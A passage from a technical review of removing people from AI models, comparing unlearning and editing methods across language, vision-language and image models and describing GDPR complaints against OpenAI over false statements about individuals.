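Han and colleagues compared these methods on 100 people from RWKU, removing one person at a time from a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Target recall is the average score on three kinds of questions about the removed person: fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions and questions designed to get around the removal. Lower is better. Neighbour recall covers closely related facts that the model should keep. The last column shows scores on a general quiz. EMMET is an editing method closely related to MEMIT.

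| Method | Target recall | Neighbour recall | General quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| In-context instruction | 12.8 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 52.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 52.1 |

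No method removed a person without damaging what the model knew about their neighbours. The in-context instruction had the lowest target recall but lowered neighbour recall by 35 points. CAE's target recall was nearly as low, and it lowered neighbour recall by 18.5 points. AlphaEdit did the least damage but left most of the knowledge about the target in place. It avoids directions that the model uses for a large sample of Wikipedia facts. The model probably uses many of the same directions for facts about famous people, so AlphaEdit may be protecting the facts it is supposed to remove.

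The best method depends on how much the neighbours matter. Han and colleagues average the amount forgotten with the amount of neighbour knowledge kept, and CAE scores highest at 78.1, followed by EMMET at 75.4. But for each point of neighbour recall lost, EMMET removed 4.7 points of target recall, compared with 3.7 for MEMIT, 3.4 for CAE and 1.9 for the in-context instruction. A company that had to remove knowledge of thousands of people might reasonably prefer EMMET, because the damage to neighbours could accumulate.

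CAE's lead is also less reliable than the table suggests. On Llama 3.1, it beat NPO by only 0.7 points on the same average. In a separate test with ten people on Llama 3, CAE had a target recall of 12.9 and a neighbour recall of 53.5. A version of NPO that disturbs the model's activations during training had 19.5 and 69.5, for a better average (75.0 against 70.3).

Removing a person from a model may unavoidably remove some information about people connected to them. If a company removes Bill Gates but keeps Melinda French Gates, it has to decide whether to keep the fact that they married. Removing that fact loses information about her, but keeping it leaves a way to identify him.

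Removing several people from the same model can also cause damage that builds up. Han and colleagues removed five people from one model in succession, including Bruce Lee and then Jackie Chan. The earlier removals lasted, as they emphasise, but removing Lee also lowered recall of Chan from 0.79 to 0.57 before anyone had tried to remove Chan. Removing Chan then lowered recall of the next person on the list, identified only as Warren, from 0.76 to 0.26. Tests that use a fresh copy of the model for each person can't detect this cumulative damage.

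An edited model may also invent facts instead of declining to answer. Chan got the nickname "Jackie" as a construction worker in Australia. When asked for that nickname, the model answered "The Smiling Assassin" after MEMIT had removed Chan, and "The Bodyguard" after AlphaEdit had. After CAE, it responded that it couldn't find any information. Replacing true statements about someone with false ones could easily leave that person worse off.

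### Questions that don't give the name

Han and colleagues also split the scores by type of question. These are the results for Llama 3, where 1 would be perfect recall:

| Type of question | Before | MEMIT | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question about the person | 0.718 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Synonyms in place of the original words | 0.590 | 0.246 | 0.068 |
| Multiple choice | 0.759 | 0.818 | 0.300 |
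| Question in another language | 0.456 | 0.361 | 0.230 |
| Reverse question, answered by the person's name | 0.880 | 0.475 | 0.296 |

After CAE, the model kept about 13% of its original score on simple questions but 34% on reverse questions. After MEMIT, it kept 54% on reverse questions, and its multiple-choice score improved slightly. CAE's multiple-choice score of 0.300 is not much better than chance if each question had four options, since guessing would then score 0.25.

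The team reports that CAE does worse when a question refers to the person indirectly, for example through synonyms. The scores show this weakness on Llama 3.1, which kept 27% of its original score on synonym questions, but not on Llama 3, which kept only 12%. CAE has more consistent trouble with reverse questions, which would be expected if the model stores a fact and its reverse separately, as the experiments on the reversal curse suggest.

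Dahal and colleagues studied the problem using connected facts in their benchmark, GONE, but they removed single facts rather than whole people. For example, someone who removes the fact that Einstein won a Nobel Prize should also check whether the model can still answer "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" They trained each method only on direct questions and kept other kinds of question for testing. In the table, a forgetting score of 1 means the model's answers have no overlap with the right ones. The last column shows recall of unrelated facts about the same subject.

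| Method on Llama 3 8B | Direct | Reverse | Several steps | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 0.514 |
| In-context instruction | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

After NPO, the model did much worse on direct questions but could still answer most reverse questions. NEDS, the team's own method, combines NPO with training on ten neighbouring facts so that the model keeps them. The model forgot far more with NEDS than with NPO alone. On a second model, Mistral 7B, NPO alone did better on reverse questions, scoring 0.730 to NEDS's 0.562.

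Dahal and colleagues chose the unrelated facts so that no chain of up to three links connects them to the removed fact. This makes the test cleaner, but facts about a real person are rarely so separate. If someone's employer is removed from a model but facts about their job title and colleagues remain, the model may still be able to infer the employer.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model that no longer answers questions about someone may still contain the answers, most clearly after refusal training. When Ma and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about an invented author, the overlap between its answers and the right ones fell from 0.979 to 0.015, but the probability it gave to the right answer was still 0.35 on average. The training had mainly made refusal more probable. After gradient ascent, by comparison, the probability of the right answer was only 0.0009.

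A refusal can also reveal that someone asked for the removal. Savelli and colleagues compared their results with a model that had never seen the removed actors. When asked when the invented Monica Hughes was born, that model guessed a date, while the refusal-trained model responded that it was not well-versed in the subject. In the one-billion-parameter model, a test for whether the actors had been in the training data scored 0.94 before refusal training and 0.91 after it, compared with 0.50 for the model that had never seen them.

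*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) similarly argues that suppressing answers about a person can leave a trace of that person in the model's activations. Such a trace doesn't show that the model can still use the information, so researchers also test whether the knowledge comes back after further training. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further and the developer can't correct them after release.

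Sondej and colleagues tested whether a model could recover what had been removed, using ten people from RWKU and four other kinds of material, such as hazardous biology and sycophantic answers. They removed each kind of material, trained the model again on related text, and measured the highest probability it reached for the right answers, or for the unwanted answers when testing behaviour such as sycophancy. They held all methods to the same strict limit on changes to the model's predictions for ordinary text.

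The team that developed RepSelect argues that removed knowledge is easy to recover because most removal methods change the wrong directions. When a model processes the material to be removed, the strongest directions in its activations mostly represent common words and broad topics that also appear in other text. Changing those directions harms other knowledge, and further training readily changes them back. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with the biology material, the 50 strongest of the directions analysed accounted for 34% of the weight change from further training, 33–41% from existing removal methods, and about 6% from RepSelect.

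RepSelect calculates the change that gradient ascent would make and then shrinks the 512 strongest components of that change. It divides each one by the square of its strength relative to the weakest of the 512, so a component 20 times as strong as the weakest shrinks to one 400th of its size. The resulting change is more specific to the material being removed.

The reduction in the probability of the targeted answers that remained after further training was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five other methods. This held for all three models and all five kinds of material tested, including the material about the ten people. The other methods did so badly partly because most of them removed almost nothing within the strict limit in a typical run. In the test with real people, the further training used half of the passages from the removal, and some of these may state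 the same facts that the test asks about, so part of the recovery could be new learning rather than the return of old knowledge. RepSelect's results are promising because they show that recovery is harder, but the model may still contain information about these people.

### Forgetting in one language

A model that no longer gives a fact in English may still give it in another language. FAME covers five languages, but each of its invented actors appears in only one of them, so it can't be used to test this. In the comparison of 100 public figures, scores on questions in other languages were still about half of the original after CAE.

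Larger tests have found similar gaps. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed facts in one language and tested access to them in 173 others. In fewer than 20% of cases, the facts were as inaccessible in the other language as in the one used for removal. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) used TOFU's invented authors and found that forgetting often carried over between closely related languages but could weaken considerably across languages and scripts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting transferred most strongly between languages that share both a family and a script, such as English and German. Removal in English or Chinese, which are common in training data, tended to affect other languages more than removal in German, Russian or Turkish did.

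*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that forgetting a fact in one language carries over to other languages when the model uses overlapping sets of weights for that fact. When the sets only partly overlap, some of the knowledge remains.

But forgetting that carries over to every language can be a sign of wider damage. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese made the target knowledge almost inaccessible in all the languages tested, while removal in Arabic left more of it. Strong forgetting often came with broad damage to other knowledge, which could be hard to see in the language of the removal. In one test that aimed to remove facts only in Arabic, the model treated with NPO scored 0.596 in Arabic on the knowledge it was meant to keep, but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages. Someone who removes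 knowledge of a person in one language therefore has to check other languages for facts that remain and for lost facts about other people.

### Whether the place matters

If a model stores facts about a person in a particular set of weights, changing those weights should remove the facts more completely than changing others. Many methods assume this. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches MLP layers for vectors that encode a particular concept and then disrupts them. But nobody knows where an ordinary model stores facts about a person, so researchers can't check whether a method has found the right weights.

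Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this problem by choosing in advance where the information would be stored. They took 1,200 profiles of invented people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network. During training, text about a group's members could change only that group's weights. They trained models with one billion and seven billion parameters this way, then tried to remove the information about three of the groups and keep the rest.

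Existing removal methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and the removed information was easy to recover. When Boglioni and colleagues directed the removal at the correct weights, even a simple gradient-based method erased the information well and made it hard to recover. This is good evidence that location can matter when researchers have confined the knowledge to known weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary training confines a person's facts in this way. Even in these models, each group's 5% was a scattered set of individual weights, not a few neurons or a layer.

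However, *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge as well as changing regions chosen by a localization method. If those experiments judged success by the model's answers, the two results are compatible. Boglioni and colleagues also found that imprecise methods could suppress answers, and saw a difference between precise and imprecise methods when they tried to recover the information.

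No study appears to have compared removing a person at their entity cell, or at the layers causal tracing picks out, with removing the same person elsewhere in the model. Han and colleagues traced facts about 100 people and found that MLP layers had the larger effect, but they didn't report removals at other layers. They did compare two token positions, using ten people. On Llama 3, editing at the last token of the name left target recall at 12.9 and neighbour recall at 53.5, while editing at the last token of the prompt left them at 14.2 and 51.4. Editing at the name was slightly better on both measures.

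Permanently disabling an entity cell would probably hide facts more than erase them. Reversing Obama's cell in Qwen2.5-7B blocked most recall when a prompt contained his name, but activating a subject's cell without the name was often enough to bring facts back. The facts must therefore be at least partly in later layers, so a question that identifies Obama indirectly might still elicit them. Researchers could test this by using the same method to make equally large changes at the cell, at the traced layers and at randomly chosen sites. They would need to compare the results on reverse questions and after further training, as well as on direct questions about him.

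## Removing a person from image generators and vision-language models

If a removal changes only how a model processes the name "Barack Obama", the model may still recognize him in a photograph. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can retrieve information about him from his face, his name or both. Image generators instead take a typed name and draw the face. In both kinds of model, separate parts may process the name and the face, so changing one may leave the other intact.

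### A face and a name can take different routes

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately 14 vision-language models recalled facts from pictures and from names. They discarded every question where the model couldn't identify what the picture showed. Even so, 11 of the 14 recalled facts less accurately from the picture than from the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, while the language model it was built on answered 30%. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% with both pictures and names.

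When these models received a name, early MLP and attention layers at the name's tokens contributed to recall, much as in GPT-2 XL. In three LLaVA models, those layers contributed little when the input was a picture. The models identified what the picture showed only in their middle or late layers, after the early layers had already run. The team then copied early MLP outputs from the original language models into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the answers that the LLaVA models had got wrong but the original language models had got right, compared with 16% when the team copied the outputs to random positions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the early layers for both pictures and names.

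An edit like ROME's, which rewrites an early MLP layer for one name, might therefore leave a LLaVA model's answers about a photograph of that person unchanged, but affect Gemma's answers whether the person is named or pictured. The study didn't test edits, and its questions covered all kinds of subjects, not just people.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, did test removal. They trained models on 60 invented people, each with 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents, and then removed five of them. One method, MMUnlearner, changes only the weights that matter most for the material to be removed, and researchers can restrict it to the language part or the vision part of the model. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent:

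| Version of the model | Facts about removed people | Identifying removed people | Facts about the other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 8.1 | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| After learning them | 98.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Language part changed | 14.3 | 20.0 | 64.0 |
| Vision part changed | 19.5 | 15.5 | 62.8 |
| Both parts changed | 21.0 | 22.7 | 65.1 |

Changing both parts worked no better than changing one, and every version lost about a third of the facts about people it was supposed to keep. The three versions ranked differently on a smaller model. Sun and colleagues conclude that neither part alone holds a person's identity.

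Removal also worked better on questions that asked for a fact about a person than on questions that asked which person a fact described. Of the cases where Qwen3-VL-8B had answered both before the change to its language part, it could afterwards supply the fact in only 4%, but it could still name the person in 60%.

A third result, which Sun and colleagues treat as a new privacy risk, is less convincing. When asked whether two items belonged to the same removed person, the smallest model answered correctly 42.5% of the time before removal and 70–92.5% afterwards. But the right answer to every question was "yes", and correct answers about the other people also rose, from 34% to 54–74%, so the model may just have become more likely to answer yes.

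### Removing 150 public figures

Invented people are convenient for benchmarks, but a model learns about them through brief extra training. *PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests removal on 1,080 public figures whom models already know, using only questions that a larger reference model could answer. A removal method receives the model, a name and one photograph. The model itself then writes the biographies, facts and questions used to remove the person.

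The benchmark gives each person five neighbours, chosen by the score

s = same occupation + same nationality − difference in birth year − difference in fame + similarity of photographs.

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the others are scaled between 0 and 1. With made-up values, another American basketball player of Michael Jordan's generation might score 1 + 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 + 0.70 = 2.45. A former wife who isn't an athlete might score 0 + 1 − 0.05 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.85. The neighbours are therefore mostly a person's peers, so the benchmark could easily miss damage to the model's representations of relatives.

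The next table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores before and after 150 people were removed at once. SGPE is the team's editing method. For open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions, the score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order.

| Test | Before | Gradient ascent | NPO | SGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed people, open questions with name | 0.777 | 0.593 | 0.618 | 0.399 |
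| Neighbours, open questions with name | 0.752 | 0.585 | 0.601 | 0.578 |
| Unrelated people, open questions with name | 0.763 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| Removed people, open questions with picture | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.519 | 0.368 |
| Unrelated people, open questions with picture | 0.629 | 0.499 | 0.522 | 0.352 |
| Removed people, filling in a blank | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.574 | 0.703 |
| Removed people, multiple choice | 0.946 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

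Gradient ascent lowered the score for the 150 removed people by 0.184, for their neighbours by 0.167 and for unrelated people by 0.163. It made the model worse at answering questions about people in general, and only slightly more so about the 150. Gradient ascent was more selective when the team removed one person at a time, lowering the score by 0.254 for the target and 0.100 for unrelated people.

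Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed after gradient ascent. A model that had lost the facts would have to guess, but this one scored 0.943, so it could still tell the true facts from the false ones. Gradient ascent had suppressed some of its answers without erasing the underlying knowledge.

The fill-in-the-blank score fell only from 0.712 to 0.688, even though that test provides no options that could remind the model of the answer. Part of the fall on open questions may not reflect lost knowledge. If the reference answer is "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" and the model answers "Honolulu", it is right but scores only 1/6, or 0.17. A removal method that makes answers shorter or oddly worded can therefore appear to cause forgetting.

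SGPE did much better on questions that gave a name. It uses a gate that applies the edit only when the input resembles material about a removed person. With pictures, though, the score fell by 0.279 for removed people and 0.277 for unrelated people, so the gate apparently failed to distinguish the two groups by their faces. The difference between names and pictures was clearer on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where SGPE lowered the score for answers about removed people from 0.606 to 0.119 when the question gave a name, but only from 0.528 to 0.414 when it gave a picture.

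### Removing part of a profile

Someone may want facts about an illness or an arrest removed from a model, but not facts about their career. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of removal request on 500 public figures: everything about the person, only sensitive facts, or a personal selection. Three language models, each answering as if it were the public figure, chose the personal selections by majority vote. This is a rough substitute for asking people what they want removed.

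The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on facts it was supposed to forget. The method combines gradient ascent with training on facts to keep.

| Request | Picture: before | Picture: after | Text: before | Text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 30% of the people | 60.44% | 13.98% | 59.97% | 62.28% |
| Sensitive facts | 65.31% | 34.80% | 60.20% | 31.20% |
| Personal selection | 62.48% | 58.86% | 57.45% | 52.72% |

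The complete removal was very effective on the picture questions, but the model could still answer text questions about the same people as well as before, so it had mostly stopped connecting their faces with the facts. It could also answer some of the picture questions again when shown new photographs of the same people.

Removing only the sensitive facts worked on both routes, probably because the method could not succeed just by making the model stop recognising the person's face. A model that did not recognise the face would also fail the questions about the person's career that it is supposed to keep answering. Asking a method to remove less can therefore better test whether it removes facts.

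The personal selections were the hardest to remove. Guang and colleagues added a penalty that compares facts about the same person,

max(0, 1.5 − (ℓ_forget − ℓ_keep)),

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens. The penalty disappears once tokens in the unwanted answer are about 4.5 times less probable (e^1.5) than those in the answer to keep. With it, accuracy on the unwanted facts fell to 23.48% with pictures and 32.28% with text, while accuracy on the other facts stayed within a point of its original level. It worked less cleanly with MMUnlearner, where some of the answers to keep got worse.

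### Steering the model while it runs

Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes activations each time someone asks a question. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, took the average difference between a model's activations when it refuses a request and when it complies, which gives a direction towards refusal. Adding this direction to every input would make the model refuse almost everything. They therefore replace an activation h with

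h + λWPh,

where λ sets the strength. The matrix P removes the directions that activations for retained people use, much as AlphaEdit's projection does, and W turns what is left into the refusal direction. For a retained person, Ph is close to zero and almost nothing changes.

They tested this on invented people from *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024), which also includes 153 real celebrities to check for side effects. The results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent:

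| People and questions | No steering | Selective steering | Steering every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to forget | 67.2 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| Same people, reworded questions and altered pictures | 68.8 | 38.4 | 7.2 |
| People to keep | 66.2 | 65.9 | 13.3 |
| Real celebrities | 78.3 | 78.3 | 4.1 |

Selective steering caused almost no damage, unlike any of the weight changes in the same comparison. But it was only about 60% as effective on reworded questions and altered pictures. Steering every input cut the score on these variants to 7.2%, so the steering direction worked on them, and the weakness was probably in deciding when to apply it.

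Steering, like edits kept in a separate memory, is easy for anyone with a copy of the model to switch off. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) describes another problem for methods that compute the steering direction from the average activation for the people to be removed. As the list grows, this average approaches the average for everyone, and the difference the method relies on disappears. The study therefore uses steering during training to change the weights permanently. Ding and colleagues derive their direction from refusals, so this problem doesn't directly apply to their method, but they tested only up to 10% of the profiles.

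Steering can also stop a model from using someone's identity for one purpose. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) found that vision-language models sometimes recognise a person when asked to estimate an age from a photograph, which makes their estimates worse. Telling the models to ignore the person's identity made no difference. Shifting the models' activations towards those for unknown people bypassed the recognition without removing the person from the model.

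### How a name becomes a face

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image generator in most of these studies, has a text encoder and an image network. The encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector eᵢ. The image network starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps, guided by the prompt through cross-attention. Each patch of the unfinished picture has a query vector q, and each token supplies a key and a value:

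kᵢ = W_K eᵢ and vᵢ = W_V eᵢ.

The patch receives a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where the weight aᵢ is larger when q matches kᵢ. If patches in the middle of the picture match the key for "Clinton", they receive that word's value, which pushes them towards Bill Clinton's features.

A closed-form edit calculates new matrices directly, without step-by-step training. Let f be the vector for the name and g the vector for a replacement such as "a person". The new matrix W′ minimises

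|W′f − Wg|² + λ(|W′p₁ − Wp₁|² + |W′p₂ − Wp₂|² + …),

where the vectors p₁, p₂, … are for words that should keep their effect. MEMIT's formula gives the solution, with W(g − f) as the required change. After the edit, the name produces roughly the key and value of "a person", and the picture shows somebody else. The rest of the image network is unchanged.

Removing one person can affect others with the same first name. The encoder processes text from left to right, so "Bill" has the same vector in "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray". If an edit is set up to redirect that vector to "a person" for Clinton and preserve it for Murray, with λ = 1 and no other constraints, the result is halfway between "Bill" and "a person".

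### One hundred celebrities

By 2024 several methods could erase a few people but worked poorly on long lists. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while trying to keep 100 others. They observed that redirecting a name's own tokens isn't enough, because the text encoder also spreads information about the name to other tokens. For example, the model could still draw a puppy after they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker.

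MACE first uses a closed-form edit to remove traces of the person from the words around the name. It then trains a small separate change for each celebrity, which reduces attention to the name in the part of the picture where that person would appear. This training concentrates on the later steps of generation because the early steps produce only a vague face that could become Paul Walker or Paul Wesley, and changing those steps would affect everyone named Paul. Finally, another closed-form calculation merges the 100 changes.

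An automatic celebrity detector checked the pictures:

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| First closed-form edit only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With separate changes, merged by a weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With separate changes, merged in closed form | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full method, concentrating on later steps | 4.31% | 84.56% |

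The weighted sum erased the 100 celebrities almost perfectly but also ruined most of the celebrities it was supposed to retain. The full method lost about nine percentage points on retained celebrities, and its overall score fell as the number of erased celebrities grew from 10 to 100.

A low recognition rate can also be misleading. Models edited with two older methods, both versions of ESD, often stopped drawing faces when given an erased name. The detector can't recognise Clinton in a picture without a face, but the model hasn't learned to draw someone else instead.

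### Damage to similar names and faces

Later studies still found shared names difficult. *Set You Straight* (2025), which used the same 200 celebrities, had trouble preserving John Lennon while erasing John Wayne. Results also depend on what replaces the erased person. *SELECT* (2025) chose a different substitute for each celebrity instead of always using "a person". This raised a combined score for erasing and preserving from 82.0 to 88.0 with an editing method called SPEED. With MACE, it erased more but preserved slightly less, and the combined score fell from 87.3 to 86.3.

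Erasing one person can also degrade pictures of people who don't share their name, because the model uses much of the same machinery to draw all faces. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) erased Bruce Lee and measured how much pictures of other celebrities changed, using a distance called FID, where lower means less change. With an earlier method, the distance was 13.11 for Tom Cruise and 6.68 for Marilyn Monroe. The paper's own method, CARE, separates what is specific to Lee from what faces have in common, and reduced these distances to 5.89 and 3.29.

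The problem is worse in some video generators. *EraseSAE* (2026) reports that after one method reduced a detector's recognition of Donald Trump to 3%, the detector recognised the other four celebrities only 52.1% of the time. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which each prompt places an erased and a retained celebrity in the same picture. A good method has to replace the erased celebrity's face without changing the other face or the background.

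*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) compared six erasure methods, including MACE, on everyday objects. Accuracy on things the model should still draw fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and it fell most for the things most similar to the erased object. Erasing a broad category often failed to erase its members, so a model that no longer drew a "vehicle" could still draw a car. The study did not test people, but a model that no longer draws a person by name could similarly still draw them from a description such as "the 42nd US president".

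### Whether the likeness is still there

Some failures occur with ordinary prompts. In *EraseSAE*'s comparison, two of the methods left the features of Trump or another target recognisable across several video frames. Training on more varied prompts can help. When *Unlearn in Context* (2026) did this for the video-game character Mario, his recognisability score fell from 12.70 to 8.60 with one method and from 11.03 to 6.00 with another.

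A model may also avoid a likeness in ordinary use but still be able to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to produce it. They erased ten objects and three art styles, then tested in several ways whether the edited models could still produce them. In one test, they searched for an input vector that would bring the erased concept back. In another, the original model carried out the first five of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how accurately it recognised unrelated ones. UCE is a closed-form edit to cross-attention.

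| Test | UCE | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| After searching for an input | 71.2% | 0.6% |
| Finishing a picture after five steps | 42.7% | 1.1% |
| Unrelated things | 75.0% | 52.2% |

Both methods seem to have worked when tested with ordinary prompts. But UCE had mainly cut the link between the word and the picture, whereas gradient ascent had removed much more of the ability to draw the thing, while badly damaging everything else. In PRMU, gradient ascent left the facts accessible, but the results don't conflict, since the models, the material and the strength of the training all differed. The experiment included no people, but a closed-form edit to a celebrity's name changes the same matrices, so the model could well keep the ability to draw the face too.

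Where a method makes its change is therefore important. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, cite evidence that image generators keep information about a concept in a few parts of the text encoder but spread it widely across the image network. Their method retrains only the encoder, until a classifier can't tell prompts with the unwanted concept from matching prompts without it. They prove that

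R_name ≤ R_generic + D.

For a person, R_name is the chance that a prompt containing the name produces the person's likeness, and R_generic is the same chance for a generic prompt. D is the largest difference between the rates at which any allowed classifier flags the two kinds of encoded prompt. If the best classifier flags 30% of prompts with the name and 10% of generic ones, D is 0.2. With that D, if generic prompts never produce the likeness, at most 20% of prompts with the name will.

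The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt used to measure D, and it holds only while the new encoder is in place. The image network is unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can reconnect the original encoder and make the model draw the person again.

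## What AI providers do when a person asks to be corrected or removed

Someone who finds a false statement about themselves in ChatGPT has to ask its developer, OpenAI, to correct or remove it. In the EU and Norway, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives such requests legal force. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data about them corrected. Two complaints against OpenAI under these rules, one about a date of birth and one about an invented murder, were still open in late 2026.

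### A date of birth that OpenAI wouldn't correct

The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him. In April 2024 noyb, the privacy group he founded, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would block everything else about him. Noyb also said that OpenAI didn't tell him what data it held about him or where the data came from.

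A filter that removed only the date would be hard to build, because a program that searches for particular text would have to cover every wrong date the model might produce, in every format and language.

OpenAI's claim that correction was impossible went further than the research supports. Editing methods could already replace a single fact, and Schrems could supply the right date. But such edits are unreliable, so OpenAI had some reason to doubt that one would solve the problem. Regulators may not accept technical difficulty as a defence. In May 2024 a European task force on ChatGPT wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

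Before Schrems, Łukasz Olejnik asked Poland's regulator to make OpenAI correct its data about him and let him see what it held.

### An invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. In its complaint to the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, noyb (2025) pointed out that the answer also contained correct details, including that Holmen comes from Trondheim, that he has three sons, and roughly the age gap between his sons.

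The model may have learned the correct details about Holmen, or it may have guessed them, since his name is recognisably Norwegian and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that invented statements like this one are new content, not copies of errors in the training data. This fits the experiments in which models also made confident errors about invented people.

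The complaint asks Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. If the model made up the murder, though, it may contain no false record to delete. An editing method such as ROME would need a fact to put in place of the murder, but the best answer about a private person is usually that the model has no information. Training the model to decline would therefore make more sense. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that Holmen can't be certain the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Even then, the new model could invent a different story about him.

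OpenAI sent Holmen a standard reply. After the case became public, a spokesperson told Euronews that the case concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since made the service more accurate (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*). ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb accepts that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer.

A search adds text from web pages to the prompt, and the model can base its answer on that text. But searching doesn't change the weights, so the model could still make something up about Holmen if it answered without searching or found nothing about him.

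### Regulators and courts

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads a case. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. In the Holmen complaint, noyb argued that this office mainly handled sales while OpenAI made its decisions in the United States, so Norway's regulator could decide the case itself. Both complaints still went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

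The Schrems case moved slowly, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Austria's regulator attempted conciliation in May 2024. In June, OpenAI answered Schrems's request for access to his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending in the autumn of 2026, nearly two and a half years after noyb filed the complaint. The Irish regulator had taken the lead in the Holmen case by June 2025, and noyb also listed that case as pending about 20 months after filing.

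In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on its supervision of AI since 2021. The report has separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or correction.

Italy's regulator acted faster, announcing a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, it fined the company for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for a lack of transparency. The fine therefore concerned OpenAI's general use of personal data, not one person's request for a correction. A court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the court found Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI and did not clear the company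 of wrongdoing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

### Names that ChatGPT couldn't write

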